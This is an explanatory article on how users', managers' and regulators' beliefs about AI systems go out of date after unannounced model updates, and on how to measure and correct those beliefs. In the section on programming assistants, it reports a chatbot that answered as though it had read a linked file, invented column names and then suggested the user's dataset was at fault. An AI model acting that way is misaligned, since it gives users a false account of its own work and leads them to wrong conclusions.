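# How decision-makers' mental models of AI systems go stale, and how to keep them calibrated

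## What it means for a belief about an AI system to be out of date

People who use, manage or regulate an AI system act on beliefs about what it does well and where it fails. Hardly any of them can look inside the system, so they form these beliefs from experience, colleagues and documents. But the system keeps changing, because its provider can retrain it, rewrite its instructions or connect it to a search engine, often under the same product name. A belief that was accurate in spring may be wrong by autumn, even if nobody made a mistake. Several fields study this problem, chiefly human-computer interaction, the engineering study of automation, and AI governance, and their vocabularies differ.

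### Mental models and folk theories

A mental model is a person's working idea of what a system does, when it succeeds and when it fails. In *Some Observations on Mental Models* (1983), the psychologist Donald Norman distinguished it from a conceptual model, which a designer or teacher draws up and which should be accurate and complete. People form a mental model by using the system, and it "need not be technically accurate" as long as it works.

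Norman watched people do arithmetic aloud on three types of pocket calculator and found large gaps in their mental models of the machines. They forgot the details of machines they had not used for a while, mixed up similar devices, and could barely run a model in their heads to work out what would happen next. They kept up habits they themselves called superstitious, because an extra key press took less effort than thinking, and they preferred a single rule that would work on every machine. Users of an AI system have the same weaknesses, but their system, unlike a calculator, changes over time.

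A mental model of an AI system should predict what the system will do. For Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, this means the user can work out what the system would have done if they had typed something else. The user doesn't need to know how the system works, much as one can set a refrigerator without knowing any thermodynamics. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, reduce the mental model to a function m(x), which is true for every input x on which the user trusts the AI's answer and false for the rest. This is crude, since people trust by degrees, but it makes a belief testable. One can compare m(x) with the system's error boundary, the line between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong, and see where the two differ.

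A folk theory is an informal causal explanation that people form for the behaviour of a system they cannot inspect. DeVito (2021), in *Adaptive Folk Theorization as a Path to Algorithmic Literacy on Changing Platforms*, imagines a queer Facebook user who wants to keep some posts away from an intolerant family. She believes that Facebook works out what a post means and shows it to people who have liked similar things, so she adds many tags that wouldn't interest her relatives. Her theory includes a mechanism as well as a prediction. Folk theories can also include the motives of the company behind the system, as Popowski and colleagues point out, and people can keep believing a theory that contradicts itself.

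People use a mental model to predict what a system will do and a folk theory to explain why it does it, so someone can predict a system's behaviour well and still explain it badly. Researchers often use the two terms interchangeably. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, criticise this habit because it blurs what a given study has measured. Their review of 88 studies also found that some examine beliefs about one particular system, while others examine lay theories of AI as a class. Beliefs about AI as a class are hard to keep current because they aren't tied to a version of any product, so no product's release notes will obviously contradict them.

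The "folk" in folk theory describes the kind of explanation, whoever gives it, so experts can hold folk theories too. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) finds them among researchers and policymakers as well as lay users. A typical one is "It's just autocomplete." This is partly true, since the underlying model does learn by predicting the next piece of text, but it is a poor guide to what a product can do once the provider has trained the model further and given it tools.

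Popowski and colleagues have good evidence that people can form accurate beliefs about opaque systems, so it matters whether those beliefs go out of date. They showed 1,250 people social media feeds, each ranked by one of 25 algorithms, and asked them to predict which of two new posts the same algorithm would rank higher. People did best when the algorithm followed a single concept, when they already knew that concept, and when the algorithm applied it as they would have. If any of those conditions failed, accuracy fell close to chance, even for algorithms as simple as a word count. When all of them held, people could predict even algorithms that ran on large language models, so complexity alone does not prevent accurate beliefs. But each participant's algorithm stayed the same throughout, while most users of commercial AI rely on systems that change.

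### Never right, gone stale, or right only on average

When someone trusts a system on a case it gets wrong, there are at least three possible faults in the belief behind that trust.

A wrong belief about an AI system may have been wrong from the start. Of the calculators Norman describes, only the four-function type needed clearing before each new problem. People cleared the others anyway, several times over, apparently because they had carried the rule over from one machine to another. This wasted only a few key presses. In a more serious example from Sanchez and colleagues, a programmer wrongly believes that a coding agent cannot read the files listed in .gitignore, which tells version-control software what to ignore, and so lets the agent send sensitive data to an outside company. This can happen even if the agent has never changed.

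A belief about an AI system is out of date when it fitted an earlier version of the system, or the setting the system used to be in, but no longer fits. DeVito describes a Facebook user whose strategy works very well for a month, then stops working because Facebook has changed something behind the scenes. Her reasoning was sound given the evidence she had, and the platform gives her few cues that this evidence no longer applies.

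A belief can also be right on average but wrong for the cases that matter. Bansal and colleagues describe a doctor who uses an AI system to predict which patients will return to hospital after discharge. The system is 95% accurate, and over a year the doctor learns that its advice on elderly patients is safe to follow. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes errors on elderly patients. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 patients are elderly and that all 20 of the new version's errors per 1,000 patients are among them. The new version is then right for only 80% of elderly patients. A hospital administrator who believes the system is 98% accurate is right overall but overestimates its accuracy for elderly patients by 18 percentage points.

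That one update leaves the doctor with a stale belief and the administrator with a true but useless one. Telling these faults apart requires some record of how the old version behaved. A belief that fits the old version's record but not the new one's has gone stale, and a belief that fits neither was never right. If a belief matches the total but not the breakdown, the problem is that it relies on an average. Each fault needs a different correction. News of the update would help the doctor but not the programmer with the .gitignore file, and hearing only the new accuracy figure could make the administrator more confident about exactly the wrong patients.

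### What can change while the name stays the same

Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, use that title phrase for changes that alter a deployed system's behaviour without public disclosure tied to a named version and a date. A product name is little help here. The name "deepseek-chat", through which programmers call a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has been available continuously since May 2024 while the model behind it has moved through several versions. And the model is only one of the parts that can change:

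- The model weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. A provider can train them further, or compress them so that the model runs more cheaply. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, pictures a doctor who enters identical findings for two patients, one before an update and one after it, and gets two different diagnoses.
- The system prompt, meaning the standing instructions that the provider puts ahead of every conversation. Lin attributes the familiar cautious "assistant voice" partly to long system prompts, so a provider could alter it in an afternoon.
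- Safety filters, which screen what goes into the model and what comes out. In the official app for DeepSeek-R1, Lin reports, filters on the company's servers interrupt or overwrite answers about politically sensitive subjects. (Training has put some of the censorship into the weights too, which makes it hard for a user to know which part has changed.)
- Routing, the choice of which model handles a given request. None of the nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall graded for their scorecard of disclosure practices reports this choice in its responses.
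- Connected tools, such as search. On a test of factual questions, GPT-4's accuracy rose by between 33% and 49% relative to the same model without retrieval, according to figures that Lin cites. Anyone who had learned not to ask GPT-4 about recent events would have had to unlearn it.
- The cases that people bring to the system. Suppose, with Hatherley, that a celebrity announces a rare diagnosis and worried patients fill the clinics. A diagnostic model that learned from data in which the condition was rare may now do worse, though nobody has touched it. The technical name is dataset shift.

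Abraham and Bucknall's longer list includes the amount of computation a provider spends on each answer, and differences between a company's chatbot and the version it sells to programmers. They also observe that governance frameworks focus mostly on the weights, although many changes happen elsewhere in the system.

Whether a belief about an AI system is accurate can depend on where the system is used as well as when. Hatherley describes two hospitals that run the same diagnostic system and update their copies separately, each on local data. A doctor who works at both could hold a belief about the system that is accurate at one hospital and wrong at the other.

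### Calibration and reliance

A belief about an AI system is calibrated when the success rate a person expects from the system on a given kind of case matches the actual rate. If a lawyer expects seven in ten of an AI assistant's case citations to be correct, and seven in ten are, the lawyer's belief is calibrated.

The definition depends heavily on the phrase "that kind of case". In *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review of research on why people use or refuse automated systems, John Lee and Katrina See separated several properties that people often conflate when they talk about "the right level of trust". They used calibration to mean the match between trust and what the automation can do. Functional specificity is the degree to which trust distinguishes between the system's functions or modes, and temporal specificity is the degree to which trust follows changes in capability over time.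 Roughly speaking, the hospital administrator lacks functional specificity, and the doctor with last year's system in mind lacks temporal specificity.

Over-reliance and under-reliance describe what people do with a system's output. Over-reliance is accepting the output when it is wrong. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) mentions the lawyers who filed a court brief containing six citations to cases that a language model had made up. Under-reliance is rejecting the output when it is right, as when a doctor overrules a correct diagnosis because an earlier version of the system misdiagnosed that disease.

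Under-reliance is harder to detect in practice because the harm is a missed benefit. Lin describes a randomised trial from 2024 in which GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than physicians with conventional resources, while physicians with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 points higher than that same group, a difference that chance could explain. Some of the physicians with GPT-4 probably discarded good advice, but the scores alone don't show whether they did that or failed to ask the right questions.

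Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) define the ideal as following the AI's recommendation if and only if it is correct. This is a much stricter standard than calibration. Suppose someone knows that a system is right nine times in ten but can't tell which answers are wrong. If they accept every answer, they will over-rely in one case in ten, even though their belief is perfectly calibrated. Whether accepting everything is sensible depends on how much time and effort a check would take and how serious the errors are. An instance of over-reliance is therefore a reason to examine someone's beliefs, but it doesn't prove that those beliefs are wrong.

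Stated trust is different from belief. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude that grows out of beliefs and shapes intentions, which then lead to action. Other pressures intervene along the way, so an operator may trust the automation but have no time to switch it on. If a survey finds that people trust a system more after reading an explanation of it, their attitude has changed, but they may not be any better at predicting the system's errors.

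### Three audiences and their evidence

Users learn about an AI system mainly from their own cases. In the setting that Bansal and colleagues study, a person repeatedly sees the AI's recommendation, makes a decision, and finds out the result. The doctor learned about the elderly patients this way. This evidence is good but narrow, because users see only the cases they handle. If outcomes arrive months later or never, users have nothing to learn from. News stories and other users fill some of the gaps.

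Managers rarely have cases of their own, so they rely on reports and forecasts to decide whether to buy an AI system and who may use it. Doyle and Ford (1997), in *Mental Models Concepts for System Dynamics Research*, quote the management theorist Jay Forrester's remark that a manager deals continuously with mental and verbal models of the corporation, which stand in for the real corporation and may be incorrect. Managers also know AI systems through such models. Reports usually average the cases, which hides the problem with the elderly patients, and forecasts may describe a version that does not exist yet.

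Regulators work from documents and rules. As Abraham and Bucknall note, regulators increasingly treat published evaluations as evidence of how a system behaves, yet an outsider often cannot confirm that the public is using the version that was evaluated. Rules also keep beliefs in place longer than memory does. The AI policies of scientific publishers show how this works, although publishers are not regulators in the legal sense. Lin quotes one from the Association for Psychological Science, which warns that some language models draw only on material published before a particular date and so "present an incomplete picture". That is fair for a model on its own, but the training cutoff reveals much less about a system that searches the web before it answers. A user who notices this can change their mind the same day, while the policy stays in force until a committee rewrites it.

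The steps for keeping beliefs accurate come in much the same order for all three audiences. The first is to find out what people believe now, because correcting a belief that nobody holds is wasted effort. The next is to detect that the system has changed and measure how wrong the old beliefs are about the new version. One measure is the compatibility score, the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. The remedy should depend on how large the errors are and where they occur. It could be a notice, an explanation, practice on new cases or an account of a real failure. The last step is to test people's predictions and decisions again, because asking whether they feel better informed is not enough to show that the remedy worked.

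## Finding out what people believe and how they came to believe it

Some people have no theory of how a system works because they don't know it exists. *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]* (Eslami, Rickman and colleagues, 2015) describes interviews with 40 Facebook users, 25 of whom did not know that an algorithm filtered their News Feed. These people thought they saw everything their friends posted, so when a friend's posts didn't appear, they often thought the reason was something in the friendship. They were surprised and angry when the researchers showed them what they had missed. A questionnaire that asked how the algorithm chose posts would have missed this belief, and might have prompted them to make up a theory on the spot.

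### How a theory forms

Eslami and colleagues (2016), in *First I "like" it, then I hide it*, studied the theories people form when they do think about the algorithm. They interviewed 40 Facebook users before, during and after showing them their feeds in a tool called FeedVis. It put each participant's feed next to everything their friends had posted, and showed how often each friend appeared in the feed.

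The interviews produced ten folk theories, which Quartz listed in *Facebook's news feed algorithm is so mysterious*. Five were about people and their popularity: the feed favours friends you interact with, posts that everyone likes, new friends, friends who resemble you, or friends who post so often that they crowd out the rest. Two were about the post itself, such as the belief that plain text reaches more people than a video. Some participants thought their own settings and the posts they hid controlled the feed, and others thought Facebook picked posts at random. The tenth theory was that Facebook is an all-seeing power that nobody can understand.

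Some participants used a display with "seams", visible hints about what the automation was doing, and quickly developed theories about it. A few hints were enough to start people reasoning, which suggests that hints could help correct stale beliefs. But some of the theories may have been only minutes old when the researchers recorded them, so they may not show what people believed beforehand.

The researchers also asked participants how they would change what appeared in their feeds. According to Quartz, their plans drew on only two of the ten theories, those about interacting with friends and about settings. Eight people couldn't think of a plan. People can sincerely hold a theory that doesn't affect what they do, so an interviewer should ask about plans as well as explanations.

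A false theory can also be useful. Quartz mentions a 1986 study by Willett Kempton, who found that some people think a home thermostat works like a tap, with more heat flowing the further they turn it. That is wrong, but people who believed it sometimes used less energy than those with a more accurate theory. Before correcting a folk theory about an AI system, it is worth checking whether it leads anyone to a bad decision.

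### How people revise a theory when the platform changes

DeVito followed 25 LGBTQ+ social media users for seven weeks in the summer of 2019. None was a professional influencer, but all had reasons to care about who saw their posts. They did a different task each week, including drawing how their posts reached other people, describing how they would react to a rumour that the distribution rules were changing, and listing every platform change they could remember from the previous four years. Near the end they wrote a letter to a social media chief executive, and each then gave an interview.

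DeVito sorted their theorising into four levels of complexity:

- Basic awareness: the person knows that an algorithm is at work but not what it does. One participant called it "internet magic".
- Causal powers: the person can name an effect, such as that the platform picks which posts friends see.
- Mechanistic fragments: the person has a list of factors that the platform might weigh, such as likes, time of posting and closeness to the author.
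- Mechanistic ordering: the person also believes they know how the factors fit together. One participant drew a rule that sent posts with a high rate of likes to the top of the feed and all others to a niche audience.

People at the two lower levels, whom DeVito calls functional theorists, made small revisions when they noticed a change. They mostly watched and waited, sometimes limited themselves to an hour of trying things out, and then adjusted habits that had worked before. People at the two higher levels, the structural theorists, gathered more information and tested it. One recruited nine friends to find out whether Facebook's different reaction buttons affected what it showed them. Three of the group only "liked" posts, three only "loved" them, three reacted as usual and one did not react at all. They charted how often the chosen pages, groups and friends came up, and concluded that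 "love" made them appear more often. That result would hold only until Facebook next changed the formula. DeVito also did not check participants' theories against how the platforms really worked, so the more elaborate theories in this study weren't necessarily more accurate.

Whether people tried to revise their theories depended largely on what they thought the platform was for, which DeVito calls the platform's spirit. People form this view from the company's stated mission, its conduct over the years and what the platform lets them do. Participants saw adapting to a change as work, and generally did it if the change fitted the platform's spirit. If it didn't, most left or used the platform less. One participant, who had valued Tumblr as a place for sexual expression, left after it banned adult content. A few structural theorists stayed and fought back. One believed that Facebook had begun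 to choose which friends deserved to be seen, and responded by looking up neglected friends and liking their old posts.

People's beliefs about a company's goals can also shape their theories of why its system behaves as it does. *Content Moderation Folk Theories And Perceptions of Platform Spirit Among Marginalized Social Media Users* (Mayworm, DeVito and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 24 people who had recently lost posts or accounts to moderation they disagreed with. Removals that seemed unfair gave them a low opinion of the platform. That opinion influenced their theory of why the platform removed posts, and the theory then reinforced the opinion. If the same thing happens with AI products, a user who thinks a provider is cutting costs may explain every odd answer that way, even if the current version is better than the last one. Interviewers should therefore ask what the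 person thinks the provider is trying to achieve.

### Generalising from one answer to another

Nobody can try a language model on every task, so people extrapolate from the answers they have seen. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) call the pattern of these extrapolations the human generalization function. They write it as b(x | x′, f), the probability that a person who has seen how model f answered question x′ assigns to f answering another question, x, correctly.

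One survey measured how people's expectations of a language model change after they see how a model answered a question. Its questions came from 79 tasks, including reasoning puzzles and subjects such as mathematics, literature and law. Each respondent estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and then revised the estimate or left it alone. The survey did not name any model and produced 18,972 examples.

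When Vafa and colleagues paired questions at random, the answer to one usually didn't change what people expected on the other. A correct answer about a television sitcom, for example, should not change what people expect on arithmetic. To find the pairs that did affect beliefs, the researchers trained BERT, a small and fairly old language model, to predict whether a person's estimate would change, given the two questions and whether the first answer was right. It scored 0.81 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so people evidently generalise in a consistent way. On 10,000 random pairs, BERT predicted an average 46% chance of a changed belief after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. How hard the questions look also seems to matter. If an AI system gets an easy question about colour right, people's expectations for a hard chemistry question barely change, but they are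 more likely to change if it gets the easy question wrong.

These habits are more sensible for judging a person than a language model, because a model's abilities don't follow human ideas of what is hard or what is similar. Vafa and colleagues found that Meta's Llama-2 70B worked out an economic quantity correctly and then failed at plain arithmetic. It also kept track of three football players swapping positions in one puzzle but lost track in another with almost the same wording. In both cases, seeing the first answer had made respondents more confident that the model would get the second question right.

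People's beliefs about a model matter because people decide which questions to give it. Vafa and colleagues define the performance of a model f when people use it as the sum over all questions x of h(x | f) × t(x, f(x)). Here h(x | f) is question x's share of all the questions people give the model, and t is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. An ordinary benchmark fixes those shares in advance, but in practice they depend on what people believe about the model, so a better model can end up with more of the questions it gets wrong.

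Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and a second can also do multivariable calculus but, oddly, not the simpler single-variable kind. The second model is at least as good on every question. A user who understands the first model's limits will give it only arithmetic and get no errors. But if the same user believes the second model can do any mathematics, and asks it all three kinds of question equally often, a third of the answers will be wrong.

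Vafa and colleagues then compared BERT's estimates of people's beliefs with the actual answers of eight models. They varied how sure a person had to be before delegating a question. When 50% was enough, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569, and the weakest model, Alpaca 7B, scored 0.466. When the person had to be 99% sure, which is equivalent to counting a wrong answer 99 times as heavily as a right one, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, and Alpaca scored 0.392. People were too confident in GPT-4 on questions it got wrong, and at that threshold such mistakes largely determine the score.

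The difference between 0.379 and 0.392 is small, the study only simulated delegation, and all eight models are long out of date. But the way people generalise isn't specific to those models, and it will cause trouble with any model whose strengths are uneven in ways people don't expect. It can also mean that an old failure still does harm after an update. If an assistant once bungled a simple date calculation, a user may have stopped giving it any contract work, and will then have no chance to see the new version do that work well.

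### Learning from the assistant and from other people

Users also learn about an assistant from what it appears to do in conversation, which can mislead them. In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025) searched public chat logs from 2023 and 2024 for requests that assumed an ability the assistant lacked. The chatbot in the logs ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and could not access the web, run code or remember earlier conversations. The researchers found at least one such request in 450 of the 11,429 conversations that involved Python code. The most common false assumption was web access, in 221 conversations. Users treated the model as a calculator in 85, asked it to run code in 84, and wanted a picture or other non-text output in 62. The total is probably an undercount, because a language model did the first screening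 and may have missed some.

The assistant often did little to correct these users. It said outright that it couldn't do something in only about a quarter of the web-access conversations. In others it replied as though it had read the page. One user asked for a program to analyse a weather dataset at a given link. The assistant invented some of the column names, and when the program crashed, it told the user to check that those columns existed in the dataset. Someone could easily conclude from that exchange that the assistant had read the file and that the file was faulty.

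Many of the same requests would be reasonable today. OpenAI gave GPT-4 a Python interpreter in 2023, first as an option for subscribers and later by default, so a user who asks a chatbot to "run this code" may be wrong about what one product can do but right about another. O'Brien and colleagues could call the belief a misconception only because they knew how the chatbot they studied was set up. A company that wants to search its own logs for misconceptions will need a dated record of what its assistant could do.

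People also pick up beliefs from how the media and advertisers describe AI. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 470 American adults to watch a short video that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, or to watch nothing. Participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or remembering things. The average rating was 2.76 after the companion video and 2.40 in the other groups. But stated trust in the models' output was lowest after the companion video, at 4.31, and highest after the tool video, at 4.77.

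Nine months later Chen and colleagues found the same effect on beliefs among 604 new participants, and this time also tested behaviour. Participants answered eight factual questions with help from a fictitious model. Half of its responses were wrong, and half, some right and some wrong, contradicted themselves. People gave the model's answer about 75% of the time, whichever video they had seen. But those who had watched the machine video went along with 57% of the self-contradictory responses, compared with 62% across all participants. A few minutes of video changed what people believed about the minds of language models but barely changed how much they relied on them, so a survey about whether AI has intentions would be a poor way to predict over-reliance.

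### Ways of asking, and what each one misses

Interviews are good for discovering beliefs that the researcher hasn't thought of. Few questionnaires about Facebook would have included the theory that it favours new friends. But interviewees can only report what they remember and can put into words. In DeVito's study, a few participants insisted that they had seen no changes on their platforms and then described several at length. Asking for a drawing or a comparison helps people who lack the vocabulary. In *What's the Folk Theory?*, French and Hancock (2017) collected metaphors for Facebook's News Feed and Twitter from 3,375 people, and in a second study used statistics to group the metaphors into folk theories. This method reaches far more people than interviews can, but a metaphor seldom reveals which cases a person expects the system to get wrong.

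In a think-aloud session, people comment on their work as they do it. This can reveal habits that nobody would mention in an interview, such as the unnecessary key presses Norman saw people make on pocket calculators. But a session covers only the cases that happen to come up, and talking through each step may make people more careful than usual.

Researchers can ask people to predict a system's output and check their answers against the system, as Popowski and colleagues did with ranked feeds. If people also state a probability, as in the survey by Vafa and colleagues, researchers can score how well calibrated they are. But a prediction doesn't include the reasons for it. Two people may both expect a summary to miss a clause, one because the file is long and the other because legal language confuses the model, and they will need different information to change their minds. Some people will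 also have had no view until the researcher asked.

Showing people a set of cases and asking which they would delegate comes closest to a real decision. But their choices also depend on how well each task needs to be done. Someone who expects an assistant to succeed 95% of the time will still keep a task that requires 99%, and someone else will delegate a task they expect it to do badly if nobody will read the result. Asking for an expected success rate with each choice makes it possible to separate what people believe about the assistant from how much error they will accept.

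Chat logs record what people did with no researcher present, but O'Brien and colleagues could not always tell a mistaken user from one who was testing the assistant with an impossible request. Annotators in their first attempt agreed only moderately, partly because they couldn't decide whether a user who asks if a program "works" believes the assistant can run it. Logs also leave out tasks people have stopped bringing to the assistant, so they are a poor source of evidence about under-reliance.

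The order of the methods also matters, because answering one set of questions can change how people answer the next. In the second experiment by Chen and colleagues, people who had watched the companion video rated the cognitive abilities of language models at 5.83 if they answered the survey first, and at 5.41 if they worked through the factual questions first. A sensible plan is to interview a few people to learn which cases to ask about, then collect predictions and delegation choices from a larger group before anyone in it sees new output, and then ask some of that group for their reasons.

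### Five questions about a summarising assistant

Suppose an insurance office has used the same document-summarising assistant for a year, and the provider has just replaced the model. The old version read only the first 50 pages of a file, kept nothing from one session to the next and used no outside sources. The new version reads whole files, remembers earlier ones and searches the web. Its summaries are shorter, however, and they often leave out exceptions that appear only in footnotes, which the old version reliably kept. These questions would expose beliefs that still fit the old version:

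1. "Imagine ten 200-page reports, each with its main finding on page 180. How many of the summaries would include that finding?" An answer near zero is stale, and the person who gives it may still be splitting long files by hand.
2. "A policy covers flood damage, but a footnote excludes basements. Out of ten policies like this, how many summaries would mention the exclusion?" Here the stale answer is the optimistic one, and it could lead someone to promise a customer cover that doesn't exist.
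3. "In March you summarised last year's version of this contract. If you upload this year's version alone and ask what has changed, what will you get?" Someone who expects the assistant to need both files has the old version in mind.
4. "A summary contains a figure that isn't in the document. Where could it have come from?" With the old version, the model had either made the figure up or miscalculated. Now it may also have come from a web page, so someone who treats every unfamiliar figure as an invention will throw out some good ones.
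5. "Here are six documents that arrived today. Which would you summarise and pass on without reading, which would you check, and which would you read yourself? When did you last see the assistant deal with one like each of them?" The dates show whether a choice rests on experience from before the update.

The set should also include a few cases that both versions handle equally well. Without them, someone who is pessimistic about all software would answer the first question much like someone whose belief has gone stale. Someone should run both versions on the actual documents before marking any answer as stale, because a provider's description of an update may be wrong about how the assistant handles this office's files.

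## Noticing that the system has changed

The insurance office knew it had a new model because the provider had announced the replacement. Otherwise, its staff would have had to notice the difference in the summaries, unless someone thought to check the provider's documents or run a test.

### Whether users notice on their own

Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025), in *What Lies Beneath?*, switched between two face-recognition models without telling the people using them. They recruited 252 people online to identify faces in portraits from the American Civil War. In each session, a participant saw one portrait and a ranked list of similar faces from an archive, compared at least three of those faces with the portrait, and marked any that showed the same person. Each participant completed eight sessions, for a total of 2,016. For each session, the software randomly picked either a 2017 or a 2021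 Microsoft model.

On the portraits in the study, the old model retrieved 54% of the true matches and returned 378 faces on average, most of them false matches. The new model retrieved 76% of the true matches and returned 20 faces on average. After every session but the first, participants saw the number of results and the waiting time for that session and the one before, along with their own accuracy ratings. They then judged whether the model had changed.

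Participants were right 48.87% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed at random. They reported a change in 57% of the cases where the model had changed and 62% of the cases where it hadn't, so their sense that something had changed was no evidence that it had. These figures also imply that the model changed in about 56% of the comparisons, so a participant who answered "changed" every time would have beaten the average.

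Many of the false alarms probably came from the portraits. Almost every session used a new one, so the results looked different whichever model had produced them. One participant thought a new model had started to consider ethnic features, but the model hadn't changed. Another saw the same two matches again and suspected it was the "same AI" when it was a different one. People who use a chat assistant have a similar problem, because they rarely ask it the same question twice.

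The number of results on the screen would have been an excellent clue, but it had no significant effect on participants' judgements. Nor did waiting time, even though the researchers slowed one of the models to 12 seconds for some participants. Only the difference between participants' own accuracy ratings had a significant effect. (The paper reports the direction of this effect inconsistently, as lowering the odds of detecting a switch in its methods section and raising them in its results section.) The ratings depended heavily on whether participants thought they had found a match. Each face they marked as a match raised the rating by about 24 points on a scale from −100 to 100, and some portraits had no match in the archive.

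Participants responded to the new model without knowing it was new. They rated it 34 on average, compared with 18 for the old one, and spent 17 seconds less on each session. Merely believing that the model had changed had almost no effect on their behavior, except that they scrolled through about two more results.

Their own performance improved only a little. When the list contained at least one true match, they found 56.05% of the matches with the old model and 62.64% with the new one, and they made about as many false identifications with each. This measure counts only the matches that the model had put on the screen, so Mohanty and colleagues seem too pessimistic when they conclude that people gain little from a better model if nobody tells them about it. If the old model retrieves 54% of all matches and people find 56% of those, they find about 30% of the total. The same calculation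 for the new model gives 48%. People can therefore benefit from an update they never notice, and presumably a bad update can also harm them without their noticing.

Regular users might do better than people who have had only eight sessions with an unfamiliar tool. But in the researchers' second study, even long-standing users who knew about the new model formed contradictory theories of how it worked.

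### How many cases it takes to be sure

There is also a statistical reason why individuals miss changes. Suppose an assistant has been right 90% of the time, and an update lowers this to 80%, which doubles the number of errors. A standard formula gives the number of cases needed from each version to detect the fall:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.8)² = 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01 = 196

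The 1.96 sets the significance level, the chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed, at 5%. The 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a fall of this size, at 80%. The answer is about 200 cases per version. Someone who sees ten cases a week would need about 20 weeks of the new version and a record of 200 cases from the old one.

| Accuracy falls from 90% to | Cases needed per version | Weeks of the new version at ten cases a week |
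|---|---|---|
| 85% | about 680 | 68 |
| 80% | about 200 | 20 |
| 70% | about 60 | 6 |
| 60% | about 30 | 3 |

A careful user could notice a collapse in accuracy within a month, but not a doubling of the error rate. A decline is even harder to notice if it affects only one type of case. If a tenth of a doctor's patients are elderly, and accuracy falls from 90% to 80% for them alone, the doctor sees one relevant case a week and needs almost four years to notice the change. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing business systems, reports that providers retire model versions within 12 to 18 months of general release, so the provider would have retired this version long before then. All these figures assume that the user learns whether each answer was right and keeps count, which few people do.

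### The dispute over GPT-4

A large group of users sees far more cases than one person, but its members rarely keep records either. By the summer of 2023 many ChatGPT users were convinced that GPT-4 had got worse, but they could not settle the question by comparing impressions. Willison (2023), a software developer, thought it more likely that the novelty had worn off and people were noticing more of the flaws, though he complained that OpenAI published no proper release notes.

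*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on the same questions. GPT-4's accuracy in judging whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. On 50 programming problems, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran as delivered and passed their tests fell from 52% to 10%.

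Many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 had lost ability. In AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that its behaviour had changed but that there was no evidence it had become less capable. The first version of the study had asked only about prime numbers, so a model that called every number prime would have scored 100%. They tested both versions of GPT-4 on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite".

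Chen and colleagues then added 500 composites of their own, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell, because the March version got about 70% of them right. They drew these composites at random, so many were even or ended in five, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a factor below 30. The March version could apparently recognise easy composites but not hard ones. The size of the measured drop therefore depends on which numbers are in the test, and anyone who builds a set of test cases has to make a similar choice about which cases to include.

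The programming result was mostly about formatting. The June version put marks around its code that make it display neatly in a chat window but stop it from running if another program uses the answer directly. When the researchers removed the extra text, the success rate was 52% for the March version and 70% for the June version. The update helped people who copied code out of a chat window but broke the software of companies that fed the answers straight into a program. In a post quoted in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, OpenAI employees wrote at the time that most metrics had improved but that performance on some tasks might have got worse.

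People sometimes cite this study as evidence that providers alter a version without telling anyone, which it didn't test. For example, *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) describes the programming result as drift "without any version change", but the original study compared two versions that OpenAI had dated and offered separately. The result is good evidence that behaviour can change a great deal in three months.

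### What providers' documents reveal

Anyone who reads a provider's documents should first check whether the model name they use is a snapshot or an alias. A snapshot is one fixed version of a model, and an alias is a name that can point to different versions over time. For example, "deepseek-chat" is an alias, and Abraham and Bucknall found that it had pointed to ten documented releases in nineteen months. On 24 April 2026, DeepSeek pointed it to deepseek-v4-flash and gave programmers three months before the alias stopped working (DeepSeek, 2026).

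Even a name with a version number can be an alias. DeepSeek later retrained V4-Flash and upgraded its API, but left its app and website unchanged. A manager who opened the app to see what the upgrade had done would have learned nothing about it. DeepSeek recorded these changes in its public changelog, but someone who saw only the name would have missed them.

Abraham and Bucknall's Silent Updates Scorecard measures how well companies document such changes. One of the two researchers answered 29 questions about each of nine providers, using public documents and the access that any programmer can get, and the other checked the evidence. The average score was 16.4 points out of 37, or 44.4%. OpenAI had the most points, with 23, and Meta the fewest, with 8. The average depends on which questions the researchers chose and how they weighted them, so the individual answers are more useful:

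| What the provider makes public | Providers that do so |
|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| A changelog | 8 of 9 |
| Safety test results in numbers | 7 of 9 |
| A documented way to stay on one snapshot | 5 of 9 |
| Which snapshot each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
| Which snapshot its chatbot is running | 0 of 7 |
| A way to match the model it serves to its published evaluation | 0 of 9 |

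The changelogs mostly record launches and prices. Only three or four providers describe changes in how an existing model behaves (the paper gives both figures), and only two point out changes that affect safety. Chatbot users get the least information, since no provider tells them which snapshot of the model they are using.

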